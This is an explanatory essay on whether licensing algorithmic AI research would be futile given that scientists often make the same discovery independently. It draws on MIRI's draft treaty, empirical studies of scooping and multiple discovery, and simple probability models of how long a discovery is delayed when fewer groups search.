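# Does independent parallel discovery make licensing algorithmic AI research futile?

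## What a research licence would do, and why critics call it futile

A research licence is official permission to do a defined kind of research that is illegal without it. Some people who fear dangerously capable AI want governments to require licences for algorithmic research, which is work on the methods by which AI systems learn and run, as distinct from adding chips or data. Critics answer that researchers in many places arrive at the same good ideas at about the same time, so a rule that stops some of them would delay progress only a little.

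Suppose a government licenses work on more efficient learning algorithms and turns down a laboratory that would have found one in January 2028. A group abroad, which the law does not cover, finds the same algorithm in January 2029. Licensing has delayed the discovery by a year but not prevented it. This counterfactual delay is the difference between when an idea arrives with licensing and when it would have arrived without it. Whether the law failed depends on what the government wanted it to achieve and how people used the extra year. Critics expect the delay to be short in most cases and the law to be expensive to enforce.

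### Why chip controls leave a gap

Most plans for restraining AI begin with compute, the computing power used to train, test or run AI systems. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps. Compute is fairly easy to police because the most advanced models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, has drafted an international agreement on this basis to hold off superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Anyone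 who owns more than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips for AI data centres, worth about $500,000 for 16 in 2025), or their equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

Such limits hold capability down only if methods don't improve. Methods have quickly become more compute-efficient, meaning they need less compute to reach the same performance. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers would then no longer need approval. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

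Ordinary computers are still far from that point. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, cites an estimate from *AI 2040*, a policy scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project. It says that training one frontier model today would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. The case for restricting research therefore depends on expected improvements in training methods.

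Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the most extreme outcome of algorithmic research. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for superintelligence and that someone will eventually find a different one, closer to what the human brain does. His evidence is the cortex, a fairly uniform structure whose design fits into a small genome. It lets people found companies and invent sciences, although nobody yet knows how it works.

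In Byrnes's account, the new method might be discovered by researchers who experiment with toy models, small programs that show an idea in miniature, and who post their papers and code online. He guesses that training a human-level system this way would take something like one gaming graphics card. Once the method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work. Tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train such a system from scratch, and knowing the location of every giant data centre would help governments only marginally.

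These numbers are guesses that rest on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes. He concedes that lucrative technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he argues that some simple ideas are hard to find. His example is causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied an elegant framework. He also expects people to find the new algorithm, with language models as no more than helpful tools. If AI systems did the research instead, licensing would be harder, because restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective (*The Closing Window*, 2026).

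A less dramatic version of the problem already exists. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) studied the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, about half of them took less compute to develop than eight H100s provide. The smallest cluster MIRI would monitor is twice that size, and Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. However, many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in large ones, and the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training, so a researcher with eight chips may have a good idea but be unable to show that it is good. Barnett nevertheless concluded that only very tight caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress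 dramatically, and that governments would probably need legal measures as well.

### What a licence could cover

A law could license people, projects or publications. One participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* wanted to reserve advanced AI knowledge for researchers with a security clearance, which amounts to licensing people. Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify research restrictions includes a project rule, under which organisations register their research plans for review before they start, and a publication rule, under which reviewers see results before they are published. A publication rule acts on diffusion, the spread of an idea from its finder to others through papers, code, staff moves, products or leaks. It does not stop the discovery itself.

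Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect US courts to permit a licence to train or release a model. A scheme that classifies research findings as secret, however, would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The nearest precedent for licensing algorithms comes from encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get a government licence to publish an encryption algorithm he had written as an academic project. A federal district court agreed with him, but the case never reached the Supreme Court, and the constitutional question remains open.

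MIRI has written the most detailed restriction on algorithmic research so far. One version of its draft treaty is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There, *Article VIII* designates five kinds of work as Restricted Research:

- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would raise their capabilities or make AI cheaper to develop, deploy or use
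- distributed or decentralised training methods, and methods tuned to consumer hardware
- AI paradigms beyond machine learning
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would classify all of this work as Controlled or Banned Research. Governments would monitor Controlled Research and open it to the body's review. They would have to prevent Banned Research altogether, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The body could revise the categories as conditions changed.

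It might need to do so early. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would still be machine learning, and a researcher with a toy model is not obviously improving the methods behind frontier models, so on a literal reading neither the first category nor the third might cover his scenario. The wording of the later version, which MIRI's *Summary* quotes, fits his scenario better because it covers training methods for general-purpose AI that would greatly raise capabilities or cut the compute required. That version also expressly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

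*Article IX* covers enforcement. Each country would give a domestic agency the job of keeping in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, telling them which research is restricted and penalising those who break the restrictions. The international body could interview people who used to do restricted research, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

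MIRI's draft agreement is a ban with monitoring rather than a licensing scheme. Nobody could apply for a permit to do Banned Research, and Controlled Research would continue under observation without a permit. The part most like a licence is the approval for medium-sized training runs, which applies to the use of chips. The draft is still a useful test case because parallel discovery threatens a ban and a strict licence in the same way. Both depend on nobody outside the rules finding the idea first.

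No country appears to license algorithmic research as of late 2026, and the public proposals of that year are mostly about other things. One US bill, which the newsletter Transformer described in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, would license the outside auditors of AI developers. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

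### The futility argument

The futility argument is the claim that licensing delays little because unlicensed or foreign researchers will soon find the same ideas. Set out in full, it has five steps:

1. New ideas follow from knowledge and tools that already exist.
2. Many groups share that knowledge and those tools, so several of them are close to any given idea at the same time.
3. A licence removes some of these groups and leaves the rest searching.
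4. The rest find the idea soon after the others would have, so the delay is small.
5. A delay that small is not worth what licensing costs in lost benefits and intrusive enforcement.

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the argument's opening steps. Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett) and his co-authors work at Mechanize, which aims to automate jobs. They describe technology as a tree of dependencies in which each invention becomes possible once its prerequisites exist, and then follows quickly. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022.

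Their main historical evidence is the multiple, a discovery made independently by two or more people or groups. They quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought multiples were the normal pattern in science. He thought the exceptions that needed explaining were singletons, discoveries that only one person or group is known to have made. Kevin Kelly argues in *Progression of the Inevitable* that if discoveries are inevitable, the people who make them should be interchangeable. According to Mechanize, the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it, which restates step 3.

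They do not go on to step 4. They write that attempts to steer technology "will only delay the inevitable", and they allow that delay may be possible even where prevention is not. They oppose delay because they expect full automation to bring abundance and longer lives, so they see every year of waiting as a loss. This is hard to reconcile with step 5. If licensing barely delays anything, it barely postpones those benefits either, and a critic who makes both arguments can object mainly to the burden of enforcement.

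Their historical cases show that restricted knowledge can leak from people who already have it, which is slightly different from others discovering it independently. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s, but the software spread over the internet.

Other writers supply step 3. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* describes a worry that research would move to places with fewer rules, while better algorithms brought artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains) within reach of a personal computer. On this view, only a global police state could then enforce a long ban. The author doubts this, because regulating other technologies has not led to that result.

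Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. They see this as a reason to include every country, though a critic could as easily see it as a reason not to start. But the six-month lag is for a company that can read the leader's papers and study its products, and a group that had to discover everything for itself might need longer.

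Byrnes is pessimistic for a different reason. He would like AI to come later, but he calls regulating people who play with toy models and post the results online "a hell of an ask". He objects on grounds of enforcement and politics, which would apply even if no two groups ever made the same discovery independently.

The five-step chain is therefore a reconstruction, because none of these writers asserts all of it. Its weakest inference is from step 3 to step 4. Even if we know that somebody else will find an idea, we know little about when. The timing depends on the discovery rate, which is the chance per year that a given searcher, or all searchers together, will find a given idea. A law could cut the combined rate by a tenth or by nine-tenths, and some people would still be looking in either case.

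### How defenders reply

The most direct reply is that far fewer people would be searching. On the book's website, *Why a research ban?* grants that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, but argues that a ban would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations". Police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest, who would also lose most of their academic funding. The percentage is a guess, and it counts people, whereas delay depends on the remaining effort, *s*, the fraction of effective research effort (from 0 to 1) that continues after licensing. A few able and well-equipped people could account for a large part of that effort. Scher informally guesses that *s* would be 0.01 to 0.1 under a worldwide prohibition. A licence in a single country would leave foreign laboratories free to continue.

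Defenders also expect a licence to slow the spread of ideas, which would undercut the first two steps. Researchers add to shared knowledge whenever they publish. The usual example is the transformer, which Google's researchers described in an open paper and Google's competitors built on. The participant who proposed security clearances argued that most progress in AI has come from researchers giving insights away. If they stopped, the groups still at work would share less knowledge each year, and all of them would be further from finding the next idea.

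The remaining reply is that the delay may be modest but is still worthwhile. The AI Futures Project concedes that people cannot prevent superintelligence, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026), but wants to slow it so that the world is ready. In its scenario, whose merits are disputed, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scher and colleagues want a halt, possibly lasting decades, to give researchers time to learn how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

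Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three aims: prevention, delay and containment. Prevention means that nobody ever makes the discovery, so a single rediscovery anywhere defeats it. Mechanize argues mostly against this aim, though even MIRI asks for less, since the title of its agreement refers only to "premature" creation. If the aim is delay, a rediscovery ends the gain but does not cancel the months or years already won. Containment means limiting who can use a discovery after someone has made it, and who rediscovers it matters most here. Containment partly survives if a rival government finds the method and keeps it secret, but ends if a student posts the code. MIRI evidently expects some rediscovery, because Article IX would have each country set up secure channels where researchers can report a restricted method they stumble on, so that officials can keep it from spreading.

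## How often scientists make the same discovery independently

The historical case for the futility argument goes back to 1922, when the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked whether inventions are inevitable and published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The best-known cases of this kind are calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed, and natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each proposed. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone at almost the same time.

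According to Allport's review *Social Change*, Ogburn reasoned that human biology changes far more slowly than culture, so improvements in people's innate abilities cannot explain the growth of technology. He attributed that growth to culture itself, the accumulated stock of materials and ideas that inventors draw on. In his view, once that stock contains the parts of an invention, somebody will put them together.

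Robert Merton developed this into a theory of how science works. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. He added that the theory was itself an example of multiple discovery, since writers from Macaulay to Einstein had come upon it before him.

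Merton's boldest claim, made in 1961 and quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". He had collected 264 cases. He also pointed to Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Later scientists made them again without knowing of his work. Merton argued that many singletons, discoveries with only one recorded discoverer, are multiples cut short. A scientist who reads that someone else has published the result usually drops the work, so history records one discoverer where there would soon have been two. This is plausible but hard to test, because any singleton can be counted as a hidden multiple.

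Merton qualified his claim that discoveries are inevitable, though people who cite him to argue that licensing is futile seldom mention this. In the 1950s and 1960s, research funders wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication" by paying for only one or a few projects on each problem. Merton warned them that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many searchers a problem needs before a solution becomes likely within a given time. If funders kept reducing the number, he wrote, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". Strict licensing would deliberately reduce the number of searchers, so it might delay discoveries in the same way.

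He also thought that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of less talented scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. If so, the effect of licensing depends heavily on whether the most able people stop their research.

### Lists without a denominator

A list of multiples, however long, cannot show how common they are. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that the compilers looked only for duplicated discoveries. Ogburn and Thomas's 148 multiples would be about half of all discoveries if science and industry had produced 300 by 1922, but about one in 2,000 if they had produced 300,000. The same problem applies to the largest list, by the psychologist Dean Simonton, which contains 1,434 multiples and took a decade of manual searching, according to Li, Lin and Wu in *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025).

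The lists also mix discoveries made days apart with discoveries made decades apart. Merton called both kinds multiples, but they have opposite implications for licensing. Bell and Gray's near-tie suggests that stopping one of them would have barely delayed the telephone. If nobody repeats a discovery for fifty years, stopping its first finder might have delayed it by most of that period.

### Studies that count the singletons too

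To find out how common duplication is, researchers need a body of work in which they can count every project, duplicated or not. Estimates from several such attempts range from a few hundredths of a percent to several percent, and much of the variation comes from differences in what they counted.

Clancy begins with a 1966 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who asked 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether other researchers had ever scooped them by publishing the same result first. It had happened to 63% at least once in their careers and to 16% more than once, but only 1.2% said that it had already happened to their current project. Clancy reasons that if people were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. This is consistent with the career figure, because a scientist who does forty projects at that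 risk has about a 64% chance of being scooped at least once.

Hagstrom's respondents decided for themselves whether a rival's paper was the same discovery, and some may have counted papers that merely overlapped with theirs, which would make the survey's figure too high. Two other features of the survey would make it too low. Anyone who had abandoned a scooped project and begun another would have answered about the new one. The survey also counted only projects that were scooped. When two teams make the same discovery, only one is scooped, so the share of projects with a duplicate should be roughly twice the share that are scooped.

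Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biology, a field with records of both the winners and the losers of races to a discovery. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to deposit each structure in an archive, the Protein Data Bank, which normally keeps it confidential until the paper comes out two to six months later. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two or more teams had deposited structures of the same protein, or a closely similar one, before the first team's structure became public. In 2013, for instance, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University deposited nearly identical models of one enzyme complex a week apart. While its paper was under review, the Leiden team learned that it had lost.

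Between 1999 and 2017 there were 1,611 such races. Just under 5% of all projects were in one, and any given project had a 2.9% chance of being scooped. (Clancy, who used an earlier version of the study, gives 2.9% as the share of proteins with more than one discoverer.) But many of the projects were on proteins whose structures had already been solved. A companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), includes only the first structure of each protein. About 7% of these were in a race, which is probably the best available estimate of how often a new discovery in any field has a near-simultaneous duplicate.

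Even this is partly an undercount, because Hill and Stein left out near-ties, including pairs of papers that a journal published side by side. Their main count also omits teams that had done their experiments but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These are the cut-short duplicates Merton had in mind, and some can be identified because many teams report in the archive when they collected their data. In the records that allow the comparison, 1,778 teams lost at this earlier stage and 979 lost after depositing, so including the earlier group would nearly triple the number of losers. Teams that gave up without depositing anything do not appear in the archive.

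On the other hand, structural biology probably has more duplication than most sciences. Researchers all know which protein structures remain unsolved, most teams use the same technique, and each protein has one correct structure. Teams are also secretive, so they cannot easily avoid working on the same protein.

When scientists raced to determine the same structure, the losers were not far behind. Those who had already deposited their structures released them about four months after the winner on average. Those who lost before depositing took about two years, partly because they enlarged their projects to make them worth publishing.

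Scientists nevertheless overestimate their chance of being scooped. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project and to estimate the chance that somebody would scoop it before publication. The average estimate was 27%, but only 8% of comparable projects in the archive were scooped. Merton described secrecy and hurried publication as normal responses to the fear of losing a race, but that fear is a poor guide to how often races occur.

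The remaining studies Clancy reviews rely on traces in published text or patent files. Painter and colleagues (2020) studied evolutionary medicine, a field that borrows many concepts from elsewhere. They listed the technical words in the field's papers up to 2006, then looked for new ones between 2007 and 2011. Of the 3,488 new words that reappeared in a later year, 197 (5.6%) had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2–3% is closer to the truth. The method would also misjudge cases where two authors used the same new word for different purposes or gave the same idea different names.

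Michaël Bikard (2020) searched PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, for pairs that later authors consistently cite together inside the same brackets. He found 10,927. The paired papers were very similar, came out at about the same time, and often appeared back to back in the same journal. This is fewer than four pairs per 10,000 papers, but that figure greatly underestimates duplication, because Bikard could detect a pair only if each paper had at least five citations and he had the full text of at least three papers citing both. Nobody knows how many papers meet those conditions. If one in 100 did, there would be nearly four pairs per 100 eligible papers, and if one in ten did, there would be fewer than four per 1,000. The method also misses cases in which the first team took all the credit.

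Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 the United States granted a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides these by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years and gets 0.02%, generously assuming that every decision concerned a real duplicate. The figure leaves out cases where only one inventor applied, and inventors who searched the records and found a rival had good reason not to apply.

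A looser test counts the patents that examiners use to reject later claims as already covered, and it gives a figure hundreds of times higher. Examiners used about 14% of the 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007 to reject applications filed between 2008 and 2017. Many of those applications only partly overlapped with the earlier patent, so the applicants could narrow their claims. Clancy estimates that inventors reinvented at most 8% of patented inventions over a decade, though he puts little weight on the number. Some apparent reinventors may have been copying, while other people who could have reinvented something searched existing patents first and gave up.

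A change at the patent office also partly tested Merton's idea that people drop work once somebody has beaten them to it. The office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, but in 2000 it began to publish most of them after 18 months. Lück and colleagues (2020) found that the number of later applications conflicting with pending ones fell by 5–15% after the change. Some inventors evidently stop when they learn of a rival, but most of the conflicting applications were still filed.

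These rates are far below Merton's "all", but they do not refute him. They measure how often two groups make the same discovery at nearly the same time, whereas he claimed that somebody would make it eventually. If 7% of discoveries have a near-simultaneous duplicate, someone else might have made the other 93% three years later or a century later.

### Promising ideas attract more rivals

Averages over all papers or patents mostly reflect minor results, which researchers have less reason to compete for. Hill and Stein tested this by estimating how promising each protein looked before anybody had solved its structure. They predicted how many citations the structure would receive, using facts available beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. More than 10% of the most promising proteins were in races, compared with less than 6% of the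 least promising. Scientists in several fields whom Hill and Stein surveyed also expected more competition for hypothetical projects with greater potential.

Other evidence supports this. Papers on proteins that teams were racing to study received 26 citations in their first five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy reports that among the scientists Hagstrom studied, those who were more highly cited were more likely to say that a rival had scooped them, even after allowing for how many papers they had written. Valuable patents, judged by signs such as whether their owners kept paying renewal fees, were also more likely to block a later application.

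Clancy concludes that science has plenty of redundancy for big ideas that people can foresee, and little for anything else. He thinks that nobody would reproduce most ordinary papers or patents within two decades if they vanished from history. He is most concerned about ideas that turn out to be important but did not look important beforehand. Few people search for those, and if one of them gives up, it may be a very long time before someone else tries.

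The evidence supports the direction of this conclusion better than its strength. Even among the most promising proteins, nearly nine in ten had no recorded rival at the same late stage. To illustrate high redundancy, Clancy supposes that important ideas have a 10% chance of being scooped each year, but he does not measure that risk across science. There may also be many important ideas that nobody foresaw. Hill and Stein's predictions explained only about 18% of the variation in proteins' citation rankings, although citations also depend on luck and on who wrote the paper.

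### Are breakthroughs usually multiples?

Li and colleagues tried to test Merton's theory on breakthroughs alone. They identified these with the disruption index, a score based on how later papers cite a given paper. It is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later authors cite the new paper and ignore the work it built on, much as buyers of light bulbs stopped buying candles.

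Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2. They grouped papers that had displaced the same predecessor and counted each group as a multiple. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, each reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s. Most groups were small, but the distribution had a long tail of very large ones. Merton had expected a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups would be much rarer. Merton's own cases, Simonton's list and the Protein Data Bank races also had long tails. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

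The long tail does not establish that conclusion. Merton's and Simonton's collections contain only discoveries made independently more than once, so their tails show how the number of co-discoverers varies among those discoveries but not how many other discoveries were made only once. A long tail does suggest that searchers crowd onto a small number of problems, which fits the evidence from proteins.

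Two papers can also displace the same predecessor without being independent. Li and colleagues count the 1953 DNA papers by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling as independent proposals of the double helix because both superseded an incorrect model by Pauling and Corey. But Watson and Crick had seen X-ray results from Franklin's laboratory before they built their model.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026) criticise the index itself in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They were responding to a different study, published in *Science* that year, but they object to all such indices. They argue that authors cite papers for many reasons, and that a change in what people cite is not necessarily a change in what they think. When they reanalysed the *Science* data, the countries with the highest share of "disruptive" papers were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), compared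 with 26.9% for China. One explanation they offer is that authors in some countries replace international references with local ones. Li and colleagues' minimum of 100 citations would exclude most obscure papers, but it does not address the objection that people cite for many reasons.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found a fault that matters more here. When two teams publish the same breakthrough, one paper cites the other, and later authors always cite both, the citing paper's score can fall from 1 to −1 because every later paper cites it together with one of its references. The ten papers on which the index disagreed most with their own measure all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs or to a single breakthrough that its authors had split between two papers. The index can therefore hide real multiples, in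 addition to the false ones that grouping by a shared predecessor can create. The long tails in the older collections do not depend on the index and are the more reliable part of the result.

### Which ideas a licence would target

Regulators can license only research that they can describe in advance. The first category in MIRI's draft treaty covers methods that make frontier models more capable or cheaper, which are goals that every large AI company already pursues. If algorithmic research resembles other sciences, these methods have the most researchers looking for them and are the most often discovered independently, so the critics' argument is strongest for this category.

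Exact duplicates should be rarer in algorithmic research than in structural biology, because a structural biologist knows exactly which protein to solve and roughly how to do it, whereas a researcher who wants cheaper training knows the goal but not which idea will reach it. But to a regulator who wants to keep training expensive, a different method that saves as much compute matters as much as a duplicate. Counts of multiples leave out such substitutes, and to that extent they understate how easily others could undo the effect of a licence.

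The brain-like algorithm that Byrnes fears is closer to the fragile kind of idea, since most of the industry is working on large language models. Stopping a few of the people looking for it might delay it much longer than stopping the same number of people working on cheaper training would delay that. But a rule broad enough to include their work would also cover many projects that nobody needs to stop.

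## Calculating the delay when fewer people search

Even if several groups find the same idea, stopping most of them could still make a significant difference. The futility argument assumes it wouldn't, and to check that we need a model of how searching leads to finding. The simplest model treats discovery as partly luck, in which each group has some chance of success each year and nobody knows in advance which will succeed.

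### How many ideas nobody finds

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested modelling multiples with the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. If researchers find a typical idea *m* times on average in some period, the chance that they find a given idea exactly *k* times is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. The chance that nobody finds it is e^(−m).

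Suppose that *m* is 1. For example, there might be 1,000 ideas to find and 1,000 successful searches, each ending at one of the ideas at random. About 368 ideas would then have no discoverer, 368 would have exactly one, and 264 would have two or more. A historian could list 264 multiples, even though 368 ideas that were just as easy to find went unfound.

If half the searching stops, *m* falls to 0.5. Nobody finds 61% of the ideas, and only 9% have two or more finders. The number of ideas found drops from 632 to 393, a loss of 38%. The loss is less than half because some of the missing finds would have been duplicates. Duplication protects somewhat against the loss of searchers, but not much when *m* starts at 1.

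Popular ideas are less likely to go undiscovered when fewer people search. If researchers would independently find an idea five times on average, the chance that nobody finds it is under 1%. That chance rises to 8% if half the searching stops and to 61% if nine-tenths of it stops.

Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199*, which summarizes his own papers, describes a 1978 test of Price's suggestion. The Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in how many multiples on Merton's list, and on Ogburn and Thomas's, had two finders, three finders and so on. When the distribution fits this well, we can estimate *m* from the multiples alone. If *m* is 1, for example, we should see about 12 discoveries with two finders for every four with three finders and every one with four. The formula then gives the number of ideas with one finder or none.

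Simonton concluded that multiples do not show that progress is inevitable. In his view, individual discoveries are so improbable that a large proportion are never made, which leaves the course of science and technology largely indeterminate. He thought the "great genius" theory was no more tenable, because luck played too large a part. In a 1979 study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he found most support for chance, followed by the zeitgeist theory that ideas are "in the air" at a given time. In *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* (2018), he recalls a Harvard sociology professor telling him that multiples proved that creativity is the output of a social system, and Simonton still rejects that inference.

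In 1983 the sociologists Brannigan and Wanner proposed a different model that gave more weight to communication. In their "negative contagious" version of the Poisson distribution, one find makes further finds less likely, as would happen if researchers dropped a problem when they heard it had been solved. This would help the critics of licensing, because recorded multiples would then understate how many people had been on course to succeed. But Simonton replied in 1986 that the contagion effect was very small in three collections of multiples, and that it ran in the opposite direction. He also calculated that under both models, over one third of discoveries are never made. He called these "nulltons".

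That figure is much less reliable than the fit to the recorded multiples, because nobody can count nulltons. In another 1986 paper, Simonton simulated discovery in six ways, some of which allowed for communication or for differences in how likely each idea was to be found. All six produced the same distribution of multiples, but the number of nulltons varied.

An *m* of 1 also conflicts with the counts that include singletons. If *m* were 1, about 42% of all discoveries made would be multiples, a far larger share than Hill and Stein found in structural biology. The conflict arises partly because historians' lists include discoveries made decades apart, and because publication stops most people from repeating a discovery.

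Ideas also differ in how many people look for them, which may explain why Li and colleagues found more very large multiples than a Poisson distribution predicts. Suppose that researchers find half of all ideas an average of 1.9 times each and the other half an average of 0.1 times. The overall average is still 1, but nobody now finds 53% of the ideas, compared with 37% before, while the share with two or more finders rises slightly, to 29%. Many ideas can therefore be missed even when multiples are common. This doesn't help a regulator much if the ideas that worry the government are all in the popular half.

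In all these calculations, "never found" means only that nobody finds the idea within the period. A longer period raises *m*, so Merton could still be right that somebody eventually finds every idea. Li and colleagues, who defend inevitability, accept that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen. A licence intended to delay a discovery needs to change only when it happens.

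### How long the first find takes

Thomas Edison in the United States and Joseph Swan in Britain both patented an incandescent lamp in 1879. If a law had stopped Edison, people would still have had Swan's lamp that year. If it had stopped both, they would have had to wait for somebody else, perhaps Alexander Lodygin in Russia, who also has a claim to the invention. We can't infer how long that wait would have been from the gap between Edison and Swan.

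Suppose that *N* groups are looking for an idea and that each finds it at a rate *h* per year. (For small values, the rate is almost the same as the yearly chance of success.) Together they find it at a rate *Nh*, and the average wait for the first find is 1/(Nh) years. If a licence leaves only a fraction *s* of the effective search, the average wait becomes 1/(sNh). Writing *W* for the original wait, the counterfactual delay is

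delay = W × (1/s − 1)

Suppose ten equally good groups work independently, and the second find comes six months after the first on average. After the first group succeeds, nine are still searching, so 1/(9h) is 0.5 and *h* is about 0.22 a year. The first success therefore takes 0.45 years on average, or a little over five months. If a licence stops five groups, the average wait doubles to 0.9 years, a delay of 0.45 years. If it stops nine, the one remaining group takes 4.5 years on average, a delay of about four years.

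The six-month gap is the delay from stopping the one group that would have come first. A regulator who stops one of the ten groups at random has a one-in-ten chance of picking that group, so the average delay is 18 days. Stopping nine groups delays the discovery by about eight times the gap, or about four years, so six months is not the most that licensing could gain.

These are averages, and a government could get a shorter or longer delay. The one remaining group has a 20% chance of finding the idea in its first year, an even chance of finding it within about three years, and about a one in nine chance of taking more than ten.

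The table shows the average delay for three original waits.

| Average wait without a licence | s = 0.9 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 days | 1 month | 9 months | 8 years |
| 0.45 years | 18 days | 5 months | 4 years | 45 years |
| 3 years | 4 months | 3 years | 27 years | about 300 years |

The largest figures hold only if nothing else changes for decades or centuries, so they are not forecasts. But the table does show that the delay grows faster as a licence removes more of the search. Removing the first half adds a delay equal to the original wait, and removing a further 40% of the original search adds eight more such waits. A weakly enforced licence might therefore achieve almost nothing while a strict one achieved a great deal. A small error in estimating *s* also matters most when *s* is close to zero.

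### Why near-ties are a poor guide to the rate

The worked example took the six-month gap as a fact about the groups. In real data, recorded gaps are a poor guide to the true average, because publication cuts races short. Suppose that every group publishes a year after its discovery and that all its rivals then give up. Historians will record only gaps of less than a year. Those gaps will average about four months if the true average is six months, and about six months if the true average is ten years.

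The share of discoveries that have a duplicate is far more informative. In this example, it would be about 86% if the true gap were six months and less than 10% if it were ten years. Studies that count discoveries made only once, as well as those made more than once, mostly find shares below 10%, which suggests that for most ideas the second finder comes long after the first.

Clancy uses the risk of being scooped to estimate how long an idea is delayed when a researcher drops it. Suppose an idea takes a year to go from conception to publication, with a 2–3% chance that somebody else publishes it first. If the researcher drops the idea and everyone else remains just as likely to publish it, there is a 97–98% chance each year that nobody does. Multiplied over 20 years, that gives a 54–67% chance that the idea remains unpublished.

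Clancy thinks this calculation, if anything, overstates how quickly others would fill the gap. If the project takes two years and the 2–3% risk covers both years, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years rises to 74–82%. But an important idea might have a 10% chance of being scooped each year, which would leave only a 12% chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years.

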